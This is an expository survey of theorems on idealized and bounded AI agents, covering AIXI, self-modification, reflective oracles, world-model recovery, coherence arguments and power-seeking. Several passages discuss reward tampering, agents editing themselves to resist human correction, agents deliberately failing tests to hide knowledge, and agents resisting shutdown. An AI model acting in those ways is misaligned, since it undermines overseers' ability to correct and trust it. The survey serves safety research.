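Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. It still gives some weight to every computable environment, so the agent meets the definition of AIXI. The policy π can be harmful or harmless, so the same construction could also keep the cart away from the stairs. An engineer who knows only that an agent is AIXI, and not which language it uses, can therefore predict very little about what it will do.

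Pareto optimality doesn't rule out any policy either. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments, because for any policy, some environment rewards exactly what that policy does.

There is no accepted definition of a natural programming language that would rule out such a perverse choice. The objection that nobody would choose such a language is reasonable for another of their examples, in which all policies look equally good to an agent with a lifetime of m steps. They concede that the language in that example is unnatural, because it has no programs of m bits or fewer. Making the agent explore more would help it escape a bad prior, but it would have to try actions that it expects to be disastrous, and some of them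 would be.

### Agents that can rewrite their goals

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) ask when an agent would leave its own goals unchanged. In their model, each action has one part that affects the world and another that chooses the policy or utility function the agent will use from the next step on. Their example is a chess program that receives a reward for winning. Because of a bug in the text interface, the program can replace a move with a command that sets its utility function to a constant 1.

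The program's choice depends on how it evaluates the future. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future situation by the utility function it will have at that time, so it submits the command. An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions. It is therefore indifferent between modifying itself and not, and may damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts what its modified self would do. Since a self with constant utility would stop trying to win, the agent does not modify itself.

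For the realistic agent, Everitt and colleagues prove that if the initial policy is optimal, every later policy chooses actions that are just as good by the original utility function. If a new policy would act worse after some percept, adopting it would yield lower expected utility than keeping the old one, because the agent gives every percept a positive probability. Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal policy leaves itself unmodified. The new theorem covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. The guarantee applies only to situations that the agent reaches.

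Everitt and colleagues themselves call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological". The theorem also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do, and that modifications don't directly affect its percepts or its utility. It doesn't cover the delusion box. The chess program won't change its utility function, but it may still tamper with the software that reports who won.

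The original goal may also be wrong, and then preserving it is harmful. If the designers intend the utility function to improve as the agent learns more about what people want, a realistic agent has a reason to make itself stop learning. It may also remove its tendency to explore, because exploring usually lowers expected utility.

### An agent missing from its own model

AIXI acts on its environment from outside. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to a person playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them. AIXI can learn that some actions lead to low rewards, but none of its hypotheses describes the machine that computes its choices. This is because it considers only environments that a program can compute or approximate from below, and no program can compute or approximate AIXI in this way. For the same reason, it has no correct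 hypothesis about a world that contains a second AIXI. Describing an agent that is part of its world is known as the problem of embeddedness.

A direct repair would be to let the agent predict its own actions and percepts as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter study this agent, joint AIXI, in a simple environment where the reward always equals the action, 0 or 1. They prove that for some sequences of actions the agent never reliably learns this rule. Those sequences aren't computable, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce one. If the agent's probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, it does learn every deterministic environment of the kind they consider.

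Simply enlarging the class of hypotheses does not work, because an agent that finds the best reply to everything in a class usually needs more computing power than anything in it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some step t, or until someone defects, and then always defect. The best reply is a strategy of the same form, so both players can be right about each other. If they also consider tit-for-tat possible, the best reply is no longer in the class.

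The solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does program T output 1 with probability greater than p?", where T may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p, and no if the probability of outputting 0 is greater than 1 − p. In the remaining cases, it may answer at random.

The random answers remove the paradoxes. Suppose a machine T queries the oracle about whether T is more likely to output 1 than 0, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. Any definite answer is wrong, because yes makes T output 0 and no makes it output 1. If the oracle instead answers yes half the time, T outputs 1 with probability 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case.

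*Reflective Oracles* (2015) proves that such an oracle exists, and Leike and colleagues show how to approximate one. At stage k, their program guesses answers to the first k questions, runs the programs they concern for k steps, and backtracks if it finds a contradiction. Each answer eventually settles, but there is no way to tell when.

An agent with this oracle can find the better of two actions, α and β, with one question. If their values are V(α) and V(β), the agent asks about a program that outputs 1 with probability (V(α) − V(β) + 1)/2. This probability is greater than 1/2 exactly when α is better. The optimal agent is therefore a program with access to the oracle, and its hypotheses can include worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself.

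Ideal learning agents can have correct hypotheses about each other and still not learn to play well. Leike and colleagues give two players dogmatic priors in a game of matching pennies and don't tell them the rules. One player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the other always plays heads, although either could do better. The agents do learn if they use Thompson sampling, picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting on it for a while. In any computable game, the probability that such an agent could gain more than a small amount by changing its strategy tends to 0.

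Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, report that the 2016 paper did not state or prove the result entirely correctly for the original version of the problem, in which the players know the game. They prove the result for this version and construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* introduces a related device, the reflective universal inductor, for the same purpose.

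These theorems make the ideal agent more realistic but not safer. The agents approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, and endless mutual defection is one such equilibrium. Leike and colleagues also keep each agent's policy separate from its environment, so nothing in the world can damage or rewrite the policy. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring dropped this separation in a 2012 model that treats the agent as bits inside the environment's computation, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is useful. They favour AIXI with a reflective oracle, though they see its unlimited computing power as its main weakness because it leaves unclear how the agent would handle repeated self-improvement.

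### Learners that change how they learn

Everitt and colleagues' theorem concerns whether an agent's goals survive self-modification, but the agent's ability to learn may not survive it. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) consider an agent that learns to classify examples and, like a Gödel machine, edits itself when it can prove that the edit raises its utility. Here the agent need only prove an immediate rise in utility, based on the evidence it already has.

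Their theorem uses the VC dimension of a family of classifiers, which is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. For example, classifiers that label points on a line by the sign of a cubic polynomial can label four points in every possible way but not five, so their VC dimension is 4. An agent that keeps raising the polynomial's degree can fit its current data more and more closely, but a close fit becomes weaker evidence that it will label new points correctly.

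Wang and colleagues consider the set of all classifiers that the agent could reach through its edits. They prove that a learning guarantee holds for all possible data sources if and only if this set has a finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each version of the agent separately isn't enough. A version with a single fixed classifier has a VC dimension of 0, but a long enough series of such versions could include every possible labelling. Most of the proof applies a standard theorem to the set of all reachable classifiers.

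They also give a rule that preserves the guarantee. The agent accepts an edit only if the new version stays inside a family of limited VC dimension, fixed in advance, and reduces the error on separate validation data by a set margin. With high probability, each accepted edit then lowers the true error by at least some amount τ. If the error starts at 30 percent, the best possible is 10 percent and τ is 2 points, the agent can make at most ten edits. The proof requires independent examples from an unchanging source, and an agent that affects its surroundings usually won't have them. It also requires that the agent can't rewrite the rule.

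Wang and colleagues prove that self-improving agents can destroy their ability to learn, but not that they usually do. They assume a utility function that directly rewards a higher VC dimension and an endless supply of edits that raise it. An agent that loses the guarantee of learning from every possible data source may also still learn from the one it actually has. They acknowledge that large neural networks often do far better than such worst-case bounds suggest.

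In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) go beyond the theorem. They hypothesise that an agent may edit itself so that human correction has less and less effect, simply because correction interferes with its utility. The agent could still pass every test of its present behaviour while losing the ability they call "teachability".

The 2025 theorem doesn't establish this, and an agent can meet its guarantee even when this is false. The guarantee compares a learner with the best classifier in its own family, so an agent that has reduced itself to one unchangeable classifier meets the standard perfectly, although no correction will affect it.

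The experiment in the 2026 paper is also weak evidence. It compared a small classifier that stopped training at a set limit with one that trained for longer. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7 and 91.5 percent. After an identical round of correction, the first improved by 0.0050 and the second by 0.0044, a difference of 0.0006, which is smaller than the reported spreads of 0.0039 and 0.0033. Neither classifier modified itself. Wang and colleagues present the experiment as a toy illustration, and the hypothesis remains untested on agents that edit their own learning.

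### From the ideal agent to a bounded one

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* defends the value of proofs about agents that nobody can run. "Future AI" is too vague to analyse, so the paper analyses an exactly defined algorithm instead, in the hope that designers can later carry its safety features over to practical systems. It adds that this transfer will need its own analysis and justification.

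*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that Everitt and colleagues' result no longer holds when the agent's rationality is bounded, and it can fail even for nearly ideal agents. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose an agent can earn up to 1 point of utility per step and values each step at 90 percent of the one before, so a perfect future is worth 10 points. The agent may choose any action whose value is within 0.1 points of the best.

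If this agent can't modify itself, its small errors lose it at most 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 1 point, so from any moment on it gets within 1 point of the best it could do. If it can modify itself, it may immediately adopt a policy that acts perfectly for 44 steps and as badly as possible after that. Seen from the first step, everything after step 44 is worth less than 0.1 points, so this choice is within the permitted error of 1 percent. A perfect agent would never make it.

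Convergence to an ideal agent isn't enough for a safety proof. A program that approximates a reflective oracle eventually gets each answer right, but at any given time it may be wrong about infinitely many questions, including one that determines whether the agent acts safely. A safety proof for the approximation would need to bound its error in every situation the agent might reach, and show that the ideal agent prefers the safe action by more than that bound.

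The unfavourable results about ideal agents can carry over to limited ones when they hold by a wide margin. An agent that is 99 percent sure it has a delusion box, and expects a reward of 0.5 from honest work, is far above the 67 percent threshold for choosing the box, so moderate errors in its estimates won't change its choice. However, a limited agent might be unable to discover the box.

Limits on computation can also cause failures. Hutter defined AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing time and program length. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), constructs a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl from taking any action.

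## What competence alone proves about an agent's world model

Most of the theorems so far assume a definition of how the agent works. A developer who has trained a neural network usually has no such definition, but can measure how well the network performs. Several other theorems assume good performance and prove what the agent must contain. They mainly concern world models, and the oldest comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals.

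### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to show that controlling a system requires a model of it. In their set-up, an event s occurs in the system, a regulator responds with r, and together they determine an outcome z. The regulator's behaviour is given by the probability p(r | s) of each response to each event. The regulator is optimal if the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, a measure of unpredictability. An outcome that is always the same has an entropy of 0, a fair coin toss has 1 bit, and a 90–10 split has about 0.47 bits.

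Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator responds to each event s with one fixed action, r = h(s). Suppose the regulator sometimes responds to s with r₁ and sometimes with r₂, and that these lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the response with the more likely outcome makes the outcome distribution more uneven, which lowers its entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to s must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without changing the entropy.

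The function h that Conant and Ashby call a model of the system may be constant. If "left" eventually brings the delivery cart to its charger from every square, a cart that always goes left is an optimal regulator, and its "model" assigns the same action to every square. Richens, Abel and colleagues make this objection in *General agents contain world models* and point out that the theorem shows only that the policy is deterministic. The entropy criterion also does not measure whether the outcome is good, so a cart that goes down the stairs every time is an optimal regulator too. Conant and Ashby noted that some optimal regulators are not models, although they considered those "unnecessarily complex". *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem relies on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

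Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that covers every good regulator. They mark some joint states of the agent and its environment as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set R of good joint states that the pair never leaves once it is inside. An observer can then interpret an agent in internal state x as believing that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x. Because the pair never leaves R, these beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and receives new observations.

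However, the beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the theorem lets an observer attribute to it a single unchanging belief, that the door is somewhere acceptable. When applied to a detective who eliminates suspects one by one, the theorem yields beliefs that change with the evidence. Virgo and colleagues accept that the attributed beliefs can be trivial, and regard the model as partly the observer's choice.

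In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) measures a regulator's model of the world by M, the number of bits that knowing either the regulator or the world saves in describing the other. As with AIXI, the K of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Let Δ be the number of bits by which switching on the regulator reduces the K of the world's output. Ruffini starts with a prior that favours short programs and proves that, given the observed output, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator is at most C × 2^(M − Δ), for some constant C. If M falls ten bits further below Δ, this bound drops by a factor of about 1,000.

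The result concerns which pairs of regulator and world are plausible, and it does not rule any out. For example, a regulator that only holds down one switch could silence a very complicated world while sharing almost no information with it. A developer also cannot calculate K exactly, because no program can.

### Competence at many goals

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and developers have since trained many capable agents without giving them an explicit model. Richens and colleagues wanted to settle an old dispute over whether such agents learn implicitly how their environment works or avoid learning it. They require competence at many different goals, because a fixed habit can be enough for a single task.

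The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. Action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and the agent always sees the current state. It must also be possible to get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible accidents. The theorem doesn't apply if the cart goes down the stairs and stays there, so the example assumes that somebody always carries it back up.

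A sub-goal is a set of states or actions that the agent must reach now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, so "go to square 3, then return to the charger" has depth 2. The agent receives a goal together with its observations and then chooses its actions. It has failure rate δ up to depth n if, for every goal of at most that depth,

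chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × the best possible chance of success.

If the best policy would reach a goal 60 percent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must reach it at least 54 percent of the time.

For any deterministic agent of this kind with n greater than 1, Richens and colleagues prove that the policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

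The proof is a procedure for questioning the agent. Suppose the floor is wet, so that "right" takes the cart from square 1 to square 2 with an unknown probability p, and otherwise the wheels slip and the cart stays put. The questioner gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- go right first, and then, in 25 attempts at "right" from square 1, reach square 2 at most k times;
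- go left first, and then, in 25 such attempts, reach square 2 more than k times.

The agent's first action shows which option it has chosen. The goal has depth 51. The first action adds one, and each attempt adds two, because the cart must get to square 1 and go right, and then land on the required square.

The agent can't influence the count after its first action, so its chance of success is the chance of getting at most k successes, or more than k, in 25 independent attempts. If p is 0.8, "more than 19" has a 62 percent chance and "at most 19" has 38 percent. At k = 20, "at most 20" has 58 percent and "more than 20" has 42 percent. So as k rises from 0, a perfect agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" at k = 20, and the estimate is 20/25 = 0.8. An agent with δ = 0.1 must switch at the same point, because at both k = 19 and k = 20 the worse option has less than 90 percent of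 the better option's chance. An agent with δ = 0.5 could switch at 19, 20 or 21, which gives an estimate between 0.76 and 0.84.

The proof needs competence on only about n of these either-or goals for each transition, so the agent may perform badly on most others. Even a high failure rate doesn't prevent recovery of the world model if the goals are deep enough. An agent with δ = 0.9 at depth 451 meets the same error bound as one with δ = 0.1 at depth 51.

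The goals are rather odd, since a delivery cart would not normally be asked to slip a specific number of times. Each goal is close to a direct question about a probability, so it is not very surprising that an agent which answers such questions well must contain the answers. Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of simple tasks would also suffice, but they do not characterise them.

### Rare events

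For δ = 0.1 and a depth of n = 51, the bound limits the error to about 0.105 for a transition of probability 0.5 and about 0.021 for a transition of probability 0.01. The second limit is about twice the probability itself. Reducing it below 0.01 requires a depth above 221, and reducing it to a tenth of the probability requires a depth of about 22,000.

This matters for safety because many disasters are rare. Suppose that going right from square 2 on a wet floor has a 2 percent chance of sending the cart skidding down the stairs. A cart that makes this move 50 times a day would fall about once a day. The chance of 25 attempts without a skid is about 60 percent, so a perfect agent prefers "at most 0 skids" to "more than 0". It answers all the either-or questions as it would if skids were impossible, so the estimate is 0. If a developer gets an estimate of 0 from an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound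 guarantees only that the true probability is at most about 4.3 percent.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect agents, and agents with limited depth, need not learn every low-probability transition. A safety check that relies on the extracted model would therefore be weakest on rare events, which are the most important ones to catch.

### Agents that care only about the next step

The theorem gives no useful bound at depth 1. Richens and colleagues prove separately that this is unavoidable for agents whose goals all concern the next state, because even a perfect agent of this kind need not contain any information about the size of any transition probability.

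The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every action is then optimal, so any choices the agent makes are consistent with this environment. The probability of moving from s to s′ in this environment can be any number between 0 and 1. The agent's choices imply that the selected action is at least as good as the alternatives, but this comparison does not limit any single probability.

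The theorem doesn't show that short-sighted agents lack world models, because an agent could have an excellent model and use it only to look one step ahead. The theorem also doesn't cover goals such as "eventually reach square 3", which have depth 1 but may take many steps.

### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. The researchers then used the procedure to query the agents with goals of various depths, up to 600.

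Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still recovered much of the environment. These are the average errors in the estimated probabilities:

| Depth setting | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

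The error fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals, at about the 1/√n rate in the theorem. Raising the depth setting for the questions above about 100 helped little, probably because the agents' own knowledge was the limit by then. After 10,000 steps, an agent had tried each action in each state only about 100 times on average.

Each agent built an explicit model from its experience and planned with it, although the procedure used only the agent's choices. So the experiment shows that questioning an agent can recover a model it is known to have, even if the agent breaks the theorem's assumption. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model acquires one. And an average error of 0.031 could easily include a serious mistake about a rare transition.

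### Random choices and local competence

The original theorem assumes the agent never randomises. Santiago Cifuentes removes this assumption in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. The questioner now looks for the value of k at which the agent becomes more likely to choose "at most k" than "more than k". The result requires δ below 1/2, because an agent that tosses a fair coin for its first action always gets at least half the best possible chance of success, even though its choices reveal nothing.

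For deterministic agents with δ below 1/2, Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Each goal offers only two sequences, such as "reach square 2 at the next attempt" or "slip at each of the next three attempts". An agent that never errs chooses the first only if p ≥ (1 − p)³, that is, if p is at least about 0.318. Varying the lengths of the two sequences narrows down p, with an error that shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound. The number of goals needed for each transition grows only in proportion to n.

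Both versions of the theorem require a single failure rate across all the test goals. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that this is unrealistic. They consider deterministic agents whose action depends only on the current state and the goal, and prove that for any failure rate below 1, there is a depth at which a non-optimal agent of this kind exceeds it. A likely reason is that small losses compound. An agent that loses 1 percent of its chance of success at each of 230 stages ends up with about a tenth of the best possible chance. The original bound would shrink to zero if n grew without limit at a fixed δ, but these non-optimal agents cannot keep δ fixed as n grows.

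Lu and colleagues instead examine one transition at a time and require competence only on goals that depend on that transition. The agent can then be wrong about the rest of the world. Their error bound is

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ),

where n is the number of attempts. The first part shrinks quickly as n grows, but the second doesn't shrink at all. For δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the bound never falls below 0.031. With 25 attempts and δ = 0.1, the three approaches compare as follows:

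| Result | Agent's choices | Competence required | Bound for P = 0.5 | Bound for P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | deterministic | all test goals | 0.105 | 0.021 |
| Cifuentes | may be random | all test goals | 0.189 | 0.087 |
| Lu and colleagues | deterministic | goals for one transition | 0.055 | 0.025 |

None of the bounds is tight enough to be useful for the rare transition. Lu and colleagues' procedure also takes the true transition probability as an input and checks whether the agent's answers are consistent with it, so it can certify only that the agent understands what the developer already knows about the environment.

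### Average performance

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst-case failure rate with an average over the test goals and allows random choices. It treats each either-or goal as a bet. Suppose one option has a 75 percent chance of success and the other 25 percent. Choosing the worse one loses two thirds of the best possible chance, so an agent whose regret on this bet is 0.1 can choose wrongly at most 15 percent of the time. If the chances are 51 and 49 percent, a wrong choice loses only about 4 percent of the best possible chance, so low regret implies almost nothing about which option the agent will choose. An agent with low average regret must therefore get most of the clear-cut bets right.

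Nayebi uses this to bound the average error of the estimated transition probabilities. The bound shrinks as the number of attempts grows, but only down to roughly the average regret. The assumption is much more realistic than a worst-case guarantee, since an evaluator can estimate an average by sampling goals. But a low average error can hide serious errors on individual transitions. In an environment with 2,000 transitions, an agent could be completely wrong about 20 of them and add at most 0.01 to the average error.

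Nayebi also shows that the recovered probabilities aren't enough to answer counterfactual questions. Suppose that "left" and "right" each have a 50 percent chance of making the cart slip. One patch of oil might cause both slips, or the two might be independent. The transition probabilities are the same in either case, so an investigator can't use them to determine whether a cart that slipped going right would also have slipped going left. Richens and colleagues describe a similar gap for cause and effect between two features of the same state. Richens and Everitt had shown in 2024 that an agent must have learned a causal model if it adapts to a wide enough range of changes in its environment. Such adaptation requires more knowledge than pursuing many goals in one environment.

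### Hidden states

Real agents rarely see the whole state of the world. Cifuentes proves that the result for random policies still holds when the agent sees only partial or noisy observations, even if every state looks the same to it. This is possible because the goals still refer to the true states. With no time limit, a blind cart that moves at random will eventually make 25 attempts at "right" from square 1. It only has to know which option is likelier when it takes its first action, and it may never find out that it has achieved the goal. Cifuentes calls this a "weirdness" of the set-up. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. A penalty for delay might also make the theorem false.

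In each of Nayebi's tests, the agent bets on whether a certain kind of observation will follow a specified series of actions. Good betting doesn't reveal the exact probabilities, because an agent should bet on an event whether its chance is 60 or 90 percent. Nayebi constructs two environments in which the best bets are the same on every test, although some of the probabilities differ.

An agent's choices between betting on an event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning show roughly how likely it thinks the event is. An agent that prefers betting on the event to a 70 percent lottery, but not to an 80 percent one, puts the event's chance between 70 and 80 percent. With K evenly spaced lotteries and average regret δ, the mean squared error of the probabilities recovered this way is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and no regret, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05.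 An average regret of 0.01 raises this bound to 0.15.

Low regret also requires memory. Suppose the cart is on square 2 and the floor looks dry, but on some days it passed a cleaner with a mop on the way. Going right is 75 percent likely to succeed on ordinary days and 25 percent likely on mopping days. A cart that doesn't remember the cleaner must make the same bet on both kinds of day about whether going right will succeed, so on average it loses at least a third of the best possible chance of winning. An agent with lower regret on such pairs must keep some record that distinguishes them. This conclusion covers only distinctions that the tests reward, so an agent that never faces a bet about wet floors doesn't need to remember the cleaner.

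### What a world model leaves open

All of these recovery theorems show that the agent's policy contains information about the environment. As Richens and colleagues say, the theorems don't show that the agent uses this information to plan, or that it knows anything in a deeper sense. A huge table listing the right first action for every goal would meet the conditions of their theorem as well as an agent that reasons, and the transition probabilities could be recovered from either.

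Richens and colleagues suggest that developers could extract a world model from a capable agent and use it to check whether plans are safe. If the agent acts consistently on a mistaken model, the same procedure recovers that model, which could help to explain the agent's errors. But even the small environment in their experiment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome, so asking 25 questions about each would take 50,000. A more efficient search needs only about five questions per combination, but an environment with a million states and five actions has five trillion combinations. The questioner also has to name the states in advance, so the procedure can't reveal a feature of the world that only the agent has noticed. And if an agent deliberately failed the test goals, it would no longer meet the theorem's condition, so the theorem would not guarantee that its answers show what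 it knows.

An accurate world model is useful for almost any purpose, so a developer who trains an agent on a sufficiently varied set of harmless goals also gives it, in principle, the information it needs to pursue harmful ones. The theorems can't determine which goals the agent will pursue, because they take the goal as given. For example, two robot carts could make identical predictions about a wet floor, and one might use them to avoid the stairs while the other used them to reach the stairs. Separate theorems address whether capable agents tend to seek power.

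## Whether capable agents maximise expected utility and seek power

The theorems about world models assume that the agent's goal is given. An older argument is meant to predict what a capable agent will do when nobody knows its goal. Its first premise is that a capable agent must maximise expected utility, because otherwise it would throw away things it values. Its second is that most utility functions favour keeping options open. The conclusion is that the agent will probably seek power, for instance by gathering resources or resisting shutdown.

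### The expected utility theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, which are outcomes with probabilities attached. It uses four axioms:

- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
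- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X to the same chance of Y, when the alternative is Z in both cases.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function u represents them, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of u. The function comes from the agent's choices. Suppose that, for the delivery cart, an on-time delivery has a utility of 1 and a lost parcel has a utility of 0. If the cart is indifferent between a certain late delivery and a lottery with an 80 percent chance of an on-time delivery and a 20 percent chance of a lost parcel, a late delivery has a utility of 0.8.

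Money-pump arguments are meant to show that an agent loses something by breaking an axiom, which the theorem doesn't show. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for each improvement. It starts with C, pays $1 to swap it for B, another $1 to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. It now has C again and $3 less.

Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* sets a stricter standard, under which the agent must lose even when it knows in advance what decisions it will face. The example above doesn't meet this standard, because an agent that foresees all three trades can stop after the first and keep B, which it prefers to C even at a cost of $1. Gustafsson gives money-pump arguments for all four axioms, but he assumes completeness in arguing for the other three, so those three arguments don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

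### Agents with gaps in their preferences

If an agent is indifferent between two pots of $10, adding $1 to either pot makes it prefer that pot. But an agent with no preference between its long-lost wedding album and a Fabergé egg may still have none when someone adds $1 to the egg. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, calls this a preferential gap. No utility function fits such an agent, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg and the egg plus $1.

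Writers on AI safety had long cited "coherence theorems", which they took to show that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to end up worse off, by its own standards, than it had to be. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley finds that none of the theorems they cited has this conclusion. Leonard Savage's theorem derives probabilities and utilities from axioms, but doesn't concern losses. The Dutch book theorems involve guaranteed losses, but restrict only an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns policies that do worse than another policy in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

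There is a money pump for completeness, though. The agent holds the egg and may swap it for the album, then swap the album back for the egg at a cost of $1. Neither swap goes against its preferences, since it has no preference between the album and the egg, even when having the egg means having $1 less. If it makes both swaps, it ends up with the egg it started with and $1 less.

Thornley replies that the agent need not make both swaps. It can follow a rule of never choosing anything it likes strictly less than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg for the album, it then keeps the album and refuses to take back the egg minus $1. He proves that the rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

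One critic responded that a money pump could establish the assumptions of the complete class theorem, and that the pump and the theorem together would make a coherence theorem. Thornley answered that this pump rules out only cyclic preferences, and that preferences can be free of cycles without being transitive. The egg's owner has no cycles in its preferences, but no utility function fits them.

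The order of the offers raises a harder problem. Suppose the agent can swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg plus $1. An agent that accepts only strict improvements refuses the first swap and misses a free dollar. Thornley's rule, as worded, doesn't clearly prevent this either, because the agent hasn't yet turned anything down when it refuses the first swap. Comparing whole plans handles both cases. The agent picks any plan for which no other available plan has an outcome it strictly prefers, and sticks to it. If chance plays no part, it never has a reason to abandon the plan, because any better option it meets later was already available at the start.

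An agent with preferential gaps can therefore avoid these losses, so the threat of exploitation doesn't force capable agents to maximise expected utility. But trained agents may still lack gaps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that developers usually align AI systems using data from people who must choose between two answers and cannot record that they find them incomparable. A system that learns from such data to give every answer a single score will have a complete ranking of answers, even though it doesn't need one to avoid money pumps. The paper argues that completeness must be dropped when a person has several competing aims, and that an assistant's payoff should then be a list of numbers.

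Even knowing that an agent has complete preferences would tell us little about its behaviour. If utilities can depend on the whole history of the world, every policy maximises some utility function, such as the one that assigns 1 to histories in which the agent follows that policy and 0 to all others. A cart that never moves maximises utility in this sense. Predicting power-seeking therefore requires an assumption about what the agent's utility depends on.

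### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, assign a reward to each state of the environment and ask which actions are optimal for most assignments. The smallest example comes from a sequel, Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. In the video game Pac-Man, the player can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. If the rewards for the three endings are 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possibilities:

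| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | right |

Going right is optimal in four cases out of six. The same fraction holds for random rewards if they are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the rewards of any two endings leaves the probabilities unchanged. Ignoring ties, each ending is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right, which leads to two of the three endings, is optimal with probability 2/3. With n endings on the right and one on the left, the probability is n/(n + 1), whether or not the agent fears death.

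For their general theorem, which doesn't require a probability distribution, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. One action "tends to be optimal" compared with another if, for every original function, at least as many rearrangements favour the first as favour the second.

For an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future, all that matters is where it ends up, either in a single state or in a cycle of states. Let D be the set of long-run outcomes available on the right, and D′ the set on the left. Suppose that swapping some pairs of states turns D′ into a part of D, and that the agent's other long-run options share no states with either set. The proof then takes four steps:

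1. Take any arrangement of rewards for which the best outcome in D′ is better than the best in D.
2. Swap the rewards of the paired states. D now contains a copy of every outcome in D′, with the reward that the original had before the swap.
3. The best outcome in D is now at least as good as the best in D′ was before, and the best in D′ is no better than the best in D was before. So D is now better.
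4. Different arrangements remain different after the swap, so at least as many arrangements favour D as favour D′.

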